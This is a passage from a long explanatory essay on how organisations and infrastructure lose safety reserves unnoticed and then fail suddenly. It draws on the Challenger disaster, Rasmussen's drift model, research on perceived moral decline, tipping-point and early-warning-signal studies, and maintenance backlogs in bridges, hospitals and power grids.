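The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals on earlier flights. They added heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan popularised the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process.

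Vaughan's later essay *System Effects*, which compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, explains how the warnings lost their force. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow one with more, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. And some became routine, until a repeated fault seemed to show that the machine was behaving as predicted.

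NASA had launched 24 shuttle missions before Challenger without losing one, and this record reinforced the belief that the shuttle was safe. The record was weaker evidence than it looked, because even if every launch had carried a 3% chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe launches would still have happened about 48% of the time.

Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the seals, but senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the damage was. The internal safety organisation had lost staff and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the way the agency was organised kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, without anyone needing to hide it.

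The case fits premise 2 imperfectly. The seals were poorly designed from the beginning, so the main decline over the years was in the standard NASA applied to them. The shrinking safety staff is a better example of a falling reserve. The case was also chosen in hindsight, because researchers study organisations that had accidents. Many others must have got used to oddities that really were harmless, and nobody investigates those. The shuttle's history shows that experts can stop seeing a danger they have documented themselves, but not how often this happens.

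### Drift under cost pressure

At NASA people at least knew about the fault. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes organisations in which no one sees the whole situation. He pictured work as happening in a space with three edges. Past the first the firm goes bankrupt, past the second the staff have more work than they will accept, and past the third an accident may happen. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both responses tend to move the work towards the third edge.

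Backup defences make this drift harder to see. When one of several safeguards lapses, there is no immediate effect, so Rasmussen expected safeguards to degenerate over time wherever cost pressure dominates. His account adds cost pressure to the pump model as a motive. The official in that model isn't unusually careless, because each cut looks safe when the other defences are supposed to be in place.

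Rasmussen's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the disaster to decisions made in different places and at different times. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries carried excess loads, and the company accepted too many passengers. Managers pressed for quick departures and had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently. Each decision helped someone work more cheaply or quickly, but no one involved could easily tell how much of the safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen thought that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, another event would very likely have set off an accident later.

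The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the idea further in a 2011 book, *Drift into Failure*. One of its cases is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in 2000 after a worn screw mechanism in its tail gave way. Over the years, the interval between lubrications had grown in steps from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550, and each step seemed reasonable because the one before had caused no trouble.

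*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces in simulation the drift that Rasmussen described. This shows that the model's assumptions are sufficient to produce drift, but not that real organisations generally behave that way. Nearly every firm is under cost pressure, yet flying has become much safer over the past half-century, so other forces must often counteract the drift. Rasmussen discusses safety campaigns, which work only while the effort continues. Regulators and insurers can also counteract it. In the shipping slump of the 1980s, however, competition neutralised the insurers and national authorities that should have restrained shipowners, according to Rasmussen. Whether reserves drift downwards in an industry thus depends on whether its inspectors are free of the pressure that affects everyone else.

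### The opposite mistake

In all of these cases people underestimate decline. People also see decline that isn't there, and this error matters just as much for the argument, because a sense that "everything is getting worse" often makes hidden erosion sound plausible.

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) tested one widespread belief of this kind, that people are becoming less moral. The belief concerns something close to a reserve that societies rely on, the willingness of strangers to help and deal honestly with one another. They compared answers to two types of survey question. One asks about change, such as whether society has become less honest over the last few decades. The other asks only about the present, such as whether the respondent was treated with respect all day yesterday. If people are becoming less moral, answers about the present should worsen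 from decade to decade.

Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 177 survey questions about change that pollsters had put to about 221,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most respondents said that morality had declined. The figure was 86% for 58 questions from 59 other countries. They also found 107 questions about the present that pollsters had put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Each was asked at least twice, at least ten years apart. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. Samples from other countries, with about 7.4 million respondents, gave a similar result.

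They also ran their own experiments, in which Americans rated from 1 to 7 how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years. In one sample, the average was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020, the year of the study. Another sample also rated people in the years before they themselves were born. They saw no decline over the forty years before their birth, but a clear decline afterwards. Handley-Miner and Travis M. (2024), in *Are people less moral than they used to be?*, repeated this experiment with 533 participants and found the same pattern, although they did not test whether the decline was real.

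Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the present looks worse than it is because news and gossip concentrate on bad behaviour, and that the past looks better than it was because bad memories fade faster than good ones. As this explanation predicts, participants thought the individuals they knew personally had become slightly better over 15 years. But the psychologists say these results make the explanation only a candidate, since people have other reasons to think well of their friends.

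This overlaps with Pauly's finding in one respect, even though his scientists remembered too little of a better past. People in the experiments dated the start of the decline to around their own birth, as if the world they were born into were the natural baseline. Someone can overestimate the changes within their lifetime and still overlook what happened before it.

#### What critics say about the numbers

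The finding that people's ratings of their contemporaries stay flat has drawn the most serious criticism. *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that most of the survey series about the present cover only about 2000 to 2015. One of the few that go back to the 1970s tracks trust in other people. The share who thought others could be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% in roughly fifty years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert's method classifies this as a negligible change.

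The year explains little of the variance in answers because people disagree with one another in any given year far more than the average moves between years. If the share of "yes" answers falls evenly from 45% to 30%, the variance due to the year is 0.15² ÷ 12, while the variance of all the yes-or-no answers is about 0.375 × 0.625. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8%, the figure the essay reports for this question. By the same arithmetic, if opinion moved by 9 percentage points, the year would explain about 0.3% of the variance. A low percentage of explained variance is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed.

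Other data confirm a fall in trust. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and was still 34% in 2023–24. But people may trust strangers less even if strangers behave as well as ever. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite research showing that cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017 in experiments using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

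*Bad to worse?* (2026), a post on a survey-data blog, questions the other half of the result, that Americans have reported decline at a constant rate for seventy years. The 177 items include more than 70 different questions, so a change in wording can hide a trend. Answers to one frequently repeated question, about satisfaction with the country's direction in morals and ethics, became steadily more negative. Answers to a second show no clear trend, though there may have been a drop after 2004.

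The Astral Codex Ten essay also suggests that people may believe in decline because each generation judges later decades by the standards it grew up with. Someone who learned in the 1940s that morality meant churchgoing and chastity would be right to see less of both today. On this view, the change people report is real, but it is a change in values rather than in how well people behave.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to both explanations. In it, 121 people talked with a language model whose training text ended in 1930 and predicted its moral judgements, for example on a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. Another 119 people did the same with a modern model. Before the conversation, participants thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. Among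 those who talked with the 1930 model, the average rating of people a century ago then fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the rating of people today barely changed, so the perceived decline disappeared. Among those who talked with the modern model, the perceived decline hardly changed. About twenty minutes of contact with old opinions was enough to remove the perceived decline, which suggests that the belief rested on little knowledge of the past. But participants may simply have judged 1930 by the standards of 2026, and the experiment cannot show how people in 1930 behaved.

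Public mood also follows politics. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 73% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats rated the moral values of the United States as poor. In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, Democrats were 11 points more likely than Republicans to say so. The country's conduct can hardly have changed that much in a year, and it cannot have become both better and worse. In 2026, 80% of Americans told Gallup that moral values were getting worse. That is close to the highest figure Gallup has recorded, but it is very weak evidence about whether any reserve has shrunk.

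A false belief in decline can do harm by diverting money and attention from real decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert note that in 2015, 76% of Americans wanted their government to give high priority to addressing the country's moral breakdown.

### Can a claim of hidden decline be refuted?

A claim that reserves are falling while everything looks normal is hard to test, because normal service is what we would expect if the claim were true. In the pump model, suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the town neglects its pumps completely and that it replaces failed ones every year. After fifty years of uninterrupted water, the auditor should lower the probability of neglect only from 50% to 47%, because even neglected pumps had a 90% chance of keeping the water running that long.

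An afternoon spent testing the pumps can provide stronger evidence for or against neglect than half a century of good service. If the auditor tests all five in year 20 and finds them working, the probability of neglect falls to about 13%. If two have failed, it rises to about 99%.

If people complain of decline equally in good times and bad, their complaints are even less useful than service records, because they give no information about whether things are getting worse. Livy lamented the collapse of Roman morals two thousand years ago, but the long history of such complaints does not show that today's are mistaken. Only evidence about conduct could show that, so the weakness in Mastroianni and Gilbert's measure of stability matters.

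If someone claims only that some important reserve somewhere is falling, no list of healthy reserves can prove them wrong. Manheim's assumption about efficiency and resilience has a milder form of this problem. A claimant can also keep changing which reserve they mean. If the pumps turn out to be sound, they can point to the mechanics instead, and if the mechanics are all at work, to public spirit.

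A claim about hidden decline can be tested if it specifies in advance what has declined and by how much. For example, "The number of standby pumps that start on demand has fallen by a third since 2000" could be shown to be false with a few days' work. Requiring such specificity is consistent with Premise 2, which says only that output is a poor guide to reserves, but it rules out treating normal-looking output as a sign of danger in itself.

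### Measuring the reserve itself

The best way to detect a gradual loss of reserves is to measure them directly instead of relying on output or mood. Rasmussen made the same point about risk management: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He recommended finding the boundaries of safe operation and making them visible to the people who work near them.

To measure a hospital's reserves, inspectors would choose a level of stress, such as twice the usual number of patients for a month, and find out how many trained nurses could actually work. At a grain store, they would weigh the grain and check that it is still edible. Where possible, they should test a reserve by drawing on it, since a generator listed in an inventory may not start. They should use the same method each time. They should also be independent of the managers they inspect, because dependence on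 those managers weakened NASA's internal safety organisation.

Vague wording can also hide a decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert observe that residents of Los Angeles might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although it was far heavier in 2022. A head nurse who reports "adequate" staffing every year may likewise have lowered the standard as staff numbers fell. Specific questions help, but they can mislead too. The Astral Codex Ten essay notes that the share of Americans afraid to walk alone near home at night was 34% in the 1960s and 37% recently, while recorded violent crime rose about two and a half times. Fear may have changed little because many people had moved to safer suburbs.

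Some reserves are hard to measure. Surveys of political trust record what people say about a government, which may differ from what they do when it tells them to evacuate. Records of how many people left before the last few floods would be better evidence, but floods are irregular and differ from one another. For complex systems, statistical early-warning signals might reveal a loss of resilience without a full measure of the reserves.

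Measurement also changes behaviour. If a regulator counts pumps, a manager under pressure to cut costs may keep the pumps and dismiss the mechanics. A count can fall without erosion, because a town that has halved its demand for water may need fewer pumps. It is therefore more useful to compare a reserve with the stress it has to meet than with its historical peak. Even then, an accurate count does not show how far the reserve can fall before the system fails.

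## Why slow decline can end in sudden failure

Some sudden failures are easy to explain. When the last of the town's five pumps breaks, the water stops at once and returns as soon as someone installs a new pump. Premise 3 is more worrying when feedback makes a failure worse and keeps it going after its original cause is gone.

### Feedback

Feedback occurs when the effects of a change in a system act back on that change. Stabilising feedback shrinks the change. When bread runs short, for example, the price rises and bakers bake more. Destabilising feedback enlarges the change, as when savers see a queue outside a bank and join it. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that stabilising feedback can also trap a system in a bad state.

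In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) describe the strength of a feedback by its loop gain, the amount of further change that each unit of change causes. In the earlier hospital example, nurses who covered for sick colleagues fell ill themselves. If ten nurses at a large hospital call in sick and the gain is 0.5, their absences cause five more, which cause two or three more, and the total levels off at 20. With a gain of 0.9, it levels off at 100. With a gain of 1 or more, it keeps growing until the hospital runs out of nurses or somebody intervenes.

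Erosion can raise the gain of a feedback loop, which is how strongly each failure leads to more failures. While a hospital has spare nurses, an absence overworks nobody and the gain is close to zero. Once the spare nurses have gone, every absence adds to a colleague's load, which can cause further absences.

### A ball in a valley

Researchers often picture the state of a system as a ball on hilly ground. A ball at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a push because stabilising feedback dominates there, whereas a ball on a hilltop rolls away at the slightest touch. Two valleys with a hill between them can represent a healthy state and a failed one.

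One of the simplest equations with this shape is

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here *x* is the state of the system, *a* is the outside support it receives, and dx/dt is the rate at which *x* changes. The term + x is the destabilising feedback, since it pushes *x* further from zero. The term − x³ is stabilising and outweighs + x when *x* is far from zero. The units are arbitrary, and a negative *x* means a poor state.

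The system rests wherever the right-hand side equals zero. When *a* = 0, it rests at x = 1 (the healthy valley), x = −1 (the failed valley) and x = 0 (the hilltop). After a small push, the system returns to a valley at a rate of 3x² − 1, the negative of the right-hand side's slope. At x = 1 the rate is 2.

| Support, *a* | Healthy state | Hilltop | Largest sudden drop in *x* the system survives | Rate of recovery |
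|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The healthy valley and the hilltop merge and disappear at a threshold of a = −0.385. Just below it, no healthy state remains, and *x* drops from 0.58 to about −1.15. When support has fallen to −0.30, it is more than three-quarters of the way to the threshold, but *x* has slipped only from 1 to 0.79. Someone watching only *x* would see a mild decline and might expect it to continue at the same pace.

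A brief shock can cause the drop earlier. Suppose a shock lowers *x* by 0.2. When *a* is 0, the system recovers. When *a* is −0.38, the shock takes *x* to 0.43, below the hilltop at 0.52, and *x* then slides down to −1.15 although support has not changed. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science as a social system, attributes collapse to the slow wearing down of the hill and not to any acute shock. In this model the shock also matters, because it determines when the system fails, while erosion determines how small a shock is enough.

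#### Why restoring support may not be enough

Once the system has failed, raising support back to −0.30 brings *x* only to about −1.13. Raising it to 0 brings *x* only to −1, although the same support used to keep it at +1. This dependence on the system's past is called hysteresis. The failed valley disappears only when *a* rises above +0.385, and *x* then jumps to about 1.15. Alternatively, with *a* at 0, a single push large enough to lift *x* above 0, even briefly, would let the system recover by itself.

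Abrams and colleagues describe the well-studied example of shallow lakes. Nutrients washed in from the land feed algae, which cloud the water and shade out the plants on the lake bed. Without those plants, the sediment is less stable and releases more nutrients. To clear the lake again, people usually have to cut the flow of nutrients far below the level that clouded it, or remove the sediment. Abrams and colleagues' economic examples include unemployment, which may stay high after a recession ends.

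### Slow recovery as a warning

It may be possible to detect the threshold in advance, because the system recovers more slowly as it gets closer. In the last column of the table, the time it takes to undo half of a small disturbance rises from 0.35 time units to 0.81 and then to 3.7. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

Small random shocks hit most real systems all the time, and slow recovery changes how such a system fluctuates. Its present state depends more on its recent past, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. In the model, the correlation between the system's deviation from its resting state at one moment and its deviation one time unit later is

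autocorrelation = e^(−rate of recovery)

so it rises from 0.14 to 0.43 to 0.83 as support falls. Shocks also pile up before the system has recovered from earlier ones. The variance of the fluctuations is inversely proportional to the rate of recovery, so it becomes more than ten times as large. Both results hold as long as the shocks are small compared with the distance to the hilltop.

These signals are attractive because an analyst can look for them without knowing the equation or the level of support. The analyst usually takes a long series of measurements, subtracts the slow trend, calculates autocorrelation and variance within a window that moves along the series, and checks whether they rise. A common measure of the trend in each statistic is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of points in time and runs from −1, if the later value is always lower, to +1, if it is always higher.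 Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, even applied the method to the dates when builders felled trees.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls such signals universal and argues that the financial crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all had distinct precursors. But one precursor it lists is volatility that was often stable or falling, whereas critical slowing down should make variance rise. So even if the crashes were predictable, they are poor evidence for this theory.

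### Systems that decline smoothly

The equation cannot show that any society has a threshold, because the threshold comes from the plus sign in front of *x*. If we change that sign, we get

dx/dt = a − x − x³

which has exactly one resting state for each level of support. As support falls, *x* falls smoothly, and if support returns, *x* climbs back by the same path. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about particular systems. It holds where destabilising feedback is strong enough and fails where it isn't.

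Slower recovery does not prove that a sudden drop is coming either. In the model dx/dt = ax − x², with *x* and *a* both positive, the healthy state is x = a and the recovery rate is also *a*. As *a* falls towards zero, the system recovers more and more slowly, but *x* shrinks to zero without a jump. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reports a transition of this type in three models of honeybee colonies in which the death rate of foraging bees gradually rises. Earlier researchers had often assumed a transition with a jump and hysteresis.

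Critics make the same complaint about "tipping points", the popular name for such thresholds. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature, the loss of Arctic summer sea ice, now seems to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. The model of racial segregation that introduced the idea to social science, in which white residents leave a neighbourhood once the non-white share passes a certain level, is also disputed. Kopp and colleagues also argue that large social changes that look abrupt often result from many events over several decades, so crediting the last one is misleading.

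*Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) counts 23 distinct features in published definitions of "tipping point". *Social tipping points everywhere?* (Milkoreit, 2023) warns against overusing the term. Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, try to repair the concept by requiring self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. The spread of smartphones does not qualify as a tipping point by this standard because it had no sharp threshold.

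Abrams and colleagues rate thresholds as weaker in social systems than in climate or ecological ones, because people can foresee a danger and act to shift the threshold. They still list the collapse of democracies as a case with all three properties, though they give only a few words of justification for each. Research on norms provides better evidence of social thresholds. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reviews models and experiments in which a group tended to switch to a new norm once about a quarter of its members had adopted it. These findings make thresholds in opinion plausible, including in public trust, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a health service or a water utility has one.

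### False alarms and missed failures

Even where a threshold exists, the warning signals can mislead. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the problem to a California trial in which an expert put the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. Any one innocent person is very unlikely to match, but in a city of millions several people might, so a person who matches could easily be innocent.

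Researchers who look for warning signals only in systems that collapsed may find them even where conditions were not getting worse. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that would die out if they fell below a certain size. They held all conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the populations towards that threshold, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. In many of these cases, two warning signals, variance and autocorrelation, still rose beforehand. A population can collapse by chance only through an unusual run of losses, which looks like slow recovery in the data. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they added that any unusually large fluctuation can mislead in this way, even if the system then recovers.

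If historians find rising autocorrelation before the fall of a state, they cannot conclude from that alone that erosion caused the fall. They would also need to know how often the same pattern appears in states that survived. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with many copies of the same system avoid this problem, because the researchers see every copy and not just those that failed.

A second source of false alarms is one-sided influence between the parts of a system. Suppose a head office affects a branch, but not the reverse. Left alone, each would recover from a disturbance at a rate of 1. If the head office affects the branch with a strength of 10, a disturbance of size 1 at the head office makes the branch swing by 3.7 before both settle down. If this influence grows over the years, the branch's variance and autocorrelation rise, although both offices recover as quickly as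 ever and no threshold is near. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) proves that stable systems with such lopsided connections can produce all the standard warning signals. The paper describes these connections as the norm in nature and society.

Some failures also happen without these signals. Abrams and colleagues explain that slowing down does not precede a collapse caused by a random shock, or by conditions that change too fast for the system to adapt. It would not precede the failure of the five pumps either, because the water pressure would stay steady until the last pump broke. An analyst can catch more failures by sounding the alarm at a weaker signal, but this also causes more false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings examined this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) and found that signals can be hard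 to identify reliably even when the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes.

### Tests on social and economic data

Financial markets provide the most detailed records. *Where does the criticality live* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) examines seven crashes in the Bitcoin futures market between 2022 and 2025. These markets have an obvious destabilising feedback. When the price falls far enough, the exchange automatically sells the holdings of traders who have borrowed too much, which lowers the price further.

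Garcia Seuma analysed each of the seven crashes in 39 different ways, because the result can depend on choices such as the length of the window. Before five of the crashes, the autocorrelation of the price rose significantly in 67% to 85% of the analyses. Before the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs, it did so in only 3% and 10%. This fits the theory, since a market can't slow down in advance of news that nobody expects. But Garcia Seuma formed this explanation after seeing the results and presents it as a hypothesis. Variance was of little use, because it rose in ordinary periods as well as before nearly every crash.

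*The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) found that, in the stock market, slowing down among small investors' orders barely predicted when the effect of large institutions' trading on prices would switch from positive to negative. It scored between 0.504 and 0.560 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

*Candidacy and Trigger* (Sestak, 2026), by the independent researcher Kristian Sestak, is the most direct test for whole countries. It compared 29 national crises with 60 periods in stable countries. A statistical model using economic, political and market data distinguished the two groups well, scoring 0.91 on the same scale. Much of the difference was already visible ten years before the crisis, but the main measure of inequality did not become more variable or more autocorrelated beforehand. Sestak concludes that some countries are fragile for a long time and that outside shocks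 determine when they fail.

If Sestak is right, the part of premise 3 about modest triggers still holds, but the weakness may be a lasting condition rather than the result of decline. The test is weak, though, because ten yearly figures are far too few to reveal most changes in autocorrelation, and inequality may be the wrong thing to measure. The 29 cases also include South Korea's currency crisis of 1997 and the peaceful division of Czechoslovakia in 1993, neither of which was a collapse in the sense used here.

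Societies may also change abruptly without any outside pressure building up. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) simulates people who adopt opinions that are gaining popularity and never return to ones they have given up. In the simulation, one dominant opinion after another rises and falls, although nothing outside the society changes. Records of political violence in China and the United States show similar bursts. The resemblance is suggestive, but many other processes could also produce bursts.

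The most favourable social results come from settings with many cases. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports slowing down in 88.2% of students before they dropped out. A college can't use that figure alone to decide whom to help, because the signal is useful only if it is much rarer among students who stay. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, addressed this problem by studying r/place, an online game in which millions of people draw on a shared canvas and one drawing often rapidly replaces another. Their system learned from thousands of these replacements and detected half of the replacements due within 20 minutes, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

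Even that performance would produce mostly false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose 100 drawings out of 10,000 are about to disappear. The system would catch 50 of them and raise a false alarm for about 366 of the others, so only one alarm in eight would be correct. Nations collapse far more rarely than that, and nobody has thousands of collapses to learn from.

The standard signals need a lot of data. In the honeybee study's simulations, Proverbio and colleagues obtained statistically significant signals from 10,000 days of records, much more than a beekeeper would normally have. In real hives, signals of slowing down appeared in the temperature records but barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better, but still only modestly. For most social systems, a direct count of reserves is probably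 more informative than the statistics of fluctuations.

### How to tell whether a social system has a threshold

To show that a particular system has a threshold, researchers would first have to identify a destabilising feedback and measure its strength. For example, when a town's taps run dry, some residents may stop paying their water bills, which leaves the utility less money for repairs, so more taps run dry. If each $1 million of lost income leads to another $1.2 million of losses, the feedback's gain is above 1 and the losses grow with each round. If it leads to only $0.3 million, the feedback still adds to the losses, but each round is smaller than the last and the decline levels off.

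Researchers could next compare many towns. If there is a threshold, towns with the same funding per household should fall into two groups, one with reliable water and one without, with few in between. Hidden differences such as corruption could also produce two groups, so researchers would have to follow the same towns as their funding fell and rose. If, for example, utilities typically failed when funding dropped below $70 per household and recovered only when it exceeded $110, that would be strong evidence of hysteresis, provided the researchers waited long enough to rule out ordinary repair delays. If reliability instead followed a single smooth line as funding fell and rose, there would be no threshold within the observed range.

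A threshold found in this way might shift. Abrams and colleagues give the example of the Amazon rainforest, which might survive having 50% of its area cleared in one climate but collapse after losing 20% in another. A safe level of funding for a water utility could likewise depend on rainfall, electricity prices and how much residents trust the town council.

Some systems, such as global finance, exist only once, so researchers have no others to compare them with. They can measure the feedbacks and study partial failures, but they cannot run the whole system past its threshold and back. Publishing the results could set off a failure, for example if a regulator announces that a bank is close to a run.

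## Maintenance and lost skills

In physical systems, the long fall in reserves described in premise 1 often happens through a backlog of overdue maintenance. A small funding shortfall each year is enough to create a large backlog over time.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a country has 1,000 bridges of evenly spread ages, and each is due for renewal after 50 years. To keep up, the country must renew 20 a year. If it pays for only 16, four more become overdue each year, and after 25 years 100 are overdue. Drivers may notice nothing, because the overdue bridges still carry traffic, but they have less spare strength to withstand a flood or an overloaded lorry.

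Late repairs tend to cost more. Paint stops rust cheaply, but once rust has eaten into a girder, engineers have to replace it. If overdue work costs double, clearing the 100 bridges would cost as much as 200 ordinary renewals, or ten years of the full renewal budget, on top of the 20 renewals the country still needs every year. Raising the budget from 16 renewals a year to 20 would only stop the backlog from growing, and a budget of 24 would take 50 years to clear it.

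Delaying a renewal can still make financial sense. A government that postpones the work for 25 years and then pays double has in effect borrowed the money at 2.8% a year after inflation. If the cost doubles in ten years, the rate is 7.2%, far more than most governments pay to borrow. Neither figure includes the closures, weight limits and accidents that drivers may face in the meantime.

### Why officials prefer to build

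A minister can hold an opening ceremony for a new bridge, but a successful repair is easy to overlook because its result is that nothing goes wrong. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found a similar problem in American elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness saved an estimated $15 in later damage.

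Repairs are also easier to cut than new construction, because managers can put off many small jobs without breaking a contract, whereas a half-built hospital is expensive to abandon. The head of the UK's National Audit Office called putting off repairs a "false economy", The Independent reported. The chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee blamed "short-term thinking, dither and delay", according to BusinessWorld.

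Funding rules can add to the bias. From 1956 the US federal government paid 90% of the cost of building interstate highways but left the states to pay the full cost of their upkeep. Congress began to help pay for resurfacing in 1976, so legislators can correct this kind of bias once they see it.

### What the condition data show

The best-known warnings about American infrastructure come from the American Society of Civil Engineers. In its latest report card, ASCE (2025) gave the country's infrastructure a C, up from C- in 2021 and the highest overall grade since the first report card in 1998. The society still projected a $3.7 trillion gap between planned investment and what the country needs. According to Equipment World's *U.S. Roads Get "D+"; Bridges a "C"*, eight of the 18 categories improved, including roads, dams and levees, while energy and rail declined.

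Civil engineers gain from higher spending on civil engineering, and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) campaigns for it. ASCE reported that speakers at its events for the report card's release argued that the investment must not stop. Darren Olson, who chairs the committee behind the grades, said in American Infrastructure's *Infrastructure's Upward Momentum Reflected in Report Card* that the society had been very successful in talking to elected officials about poor conditions. The grades can still be accurate despite this interest, and ASCE did raise the overall grade. But a funding gap is a poor measure of decay, because it also grows when engineers adopt a higher standard or expect more demand. ENR's *US Infrastructure Grade Improves to a C on ASCE Report Card* links the lower energy grade partly to electric vehicles and data storage, which put new stress on the grid but are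 not signs of neglect.

In *Transportation Infrastructure in the US*, the economists Duranton, Nagpal and Turner (2020) looked at physical measurements and found that most of the country's transport infrastructure was not deteriorating. Over about a generation, the condition of the interstate highways improved consistently while traffic roughly doubled. Bridges stayed about the same, but subways probably deteriorated. The economists concluded that the evidence did not support massive new spending.

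Newer bridge data are mixed. In the federal government's National Bridge Inventory, the share of bridges in poor condition fell from about 10% in 2014 to about 7% in 2024, as states dealt with many of their worst bridges. The share in good condition also fell by a few points, to about 44%, so a larger share is now rated fair, the middle category.

None of this evidence covers water and sewer pipes. In the Cato Institute research brief *Transportation Infrastructure in the United States*, Duranton and colleagues called for "even a rudimentary inventory" of American water and sewer infrastructure. The country lacks the inventory that would settle whether premise 1 applies to those systems.

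British public buildings provide stronger evidence of erosion. In January 2025, the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, put their maintenance backlog at £49 billion or more. Defence sites, schools and National Health Service (NHS) properties account for 88% of it. By comparison, the government's freehold property was worth about £192 billion in March 2024, according to a UK Parliament committee. Building and equipment failures disrupt NHS clinical services about 5,400 times a year. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining public service facilities* (2025) records that senior civil servants consider the risk from unsafe property greater than the government can accept.

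A maintenance backlog at one date does not prove a decline, and the official data are incomplete and partly out of date. For hospitals, however, the backlog can be compared over time. NHS trusts in England reported a little over £4 billion in 2014–15 and £13.8 billion in 2023–24. Higher building costs explain only part of that increase, so English hospitals fit premise 1 well, whereas American interstates do not fit it at all over the same period.

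### Damage that inspectors could not see

Condition data are only as reliable as the inspections that produce them. About 100 metres of Dresden's Carola Bridge, which dated from 1971, fell into the Elbe at around 3 a.m. on 11 September 2024. Nobody was hurt, though a tram had crossed minutes earlier. The city had already renovated two of the bridge's three parallel decks and planned to start on the third, the one that fell, in 2025.

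The bridge's deck depended on tensioned steel wires inside the concrete. Investigators led by Steffen Marx, an engineer at Dresden's technical university, found that moisture had reached the steel during construction and started fine cracks, which spread over five decades of traffic. As wires broke one after another, the rest took over the load. The investigators thought that a drop in temperature on the night of the collapse helped cause the final break. Inspectors had examined the bridge regularly but could not see the steel, and Marx concluded that the usual methods could not have predicted the collapse.

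The bridge lost reserve strength over many years while still carrying traffic normally, until a modest trigger made it fail. But the cause was a vulnerable type of steel more than neglect, so a larger repair budget might not have prevented the failure. The case also shows a limit of American road data, because a smooth surface reveals little about the steel beneath it. Engineers have since fitted similar bridges with sensors that pick up the sound of snapping wires. In November 2024, officials in Saxony closed a bridge at Bad Schandau that contains the same kind of steel. They reopened it in April 2025 after a load test.

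### Two electricity systems

Erosion is easier to track in electricity grids because operators publish how much capacity is working and how much they need. South Africa and Cuba both let their power stations deteriorate for years, with different results.

#### South Africa

Eskom, South Africa's state-owned utility, began "load shedding" in late 2007, cutting power to one area after another so that demand did not exceed supply. A government white paper had warned in 1998 that the country would need new capacity by about 2007, but ministers delayed the decision to build. Two giant coal stations then opened years late and broke down often. To maintain supply, managers ran the old stations hard and postponed their maintenance, while corruption, sabotage and debt made repairs harder. The share of Eskom's capacity available to generate fell from about 85% around 2010 to about 55% in the year to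 March 2024. In 2023 the utility cut power on more than 300 days.

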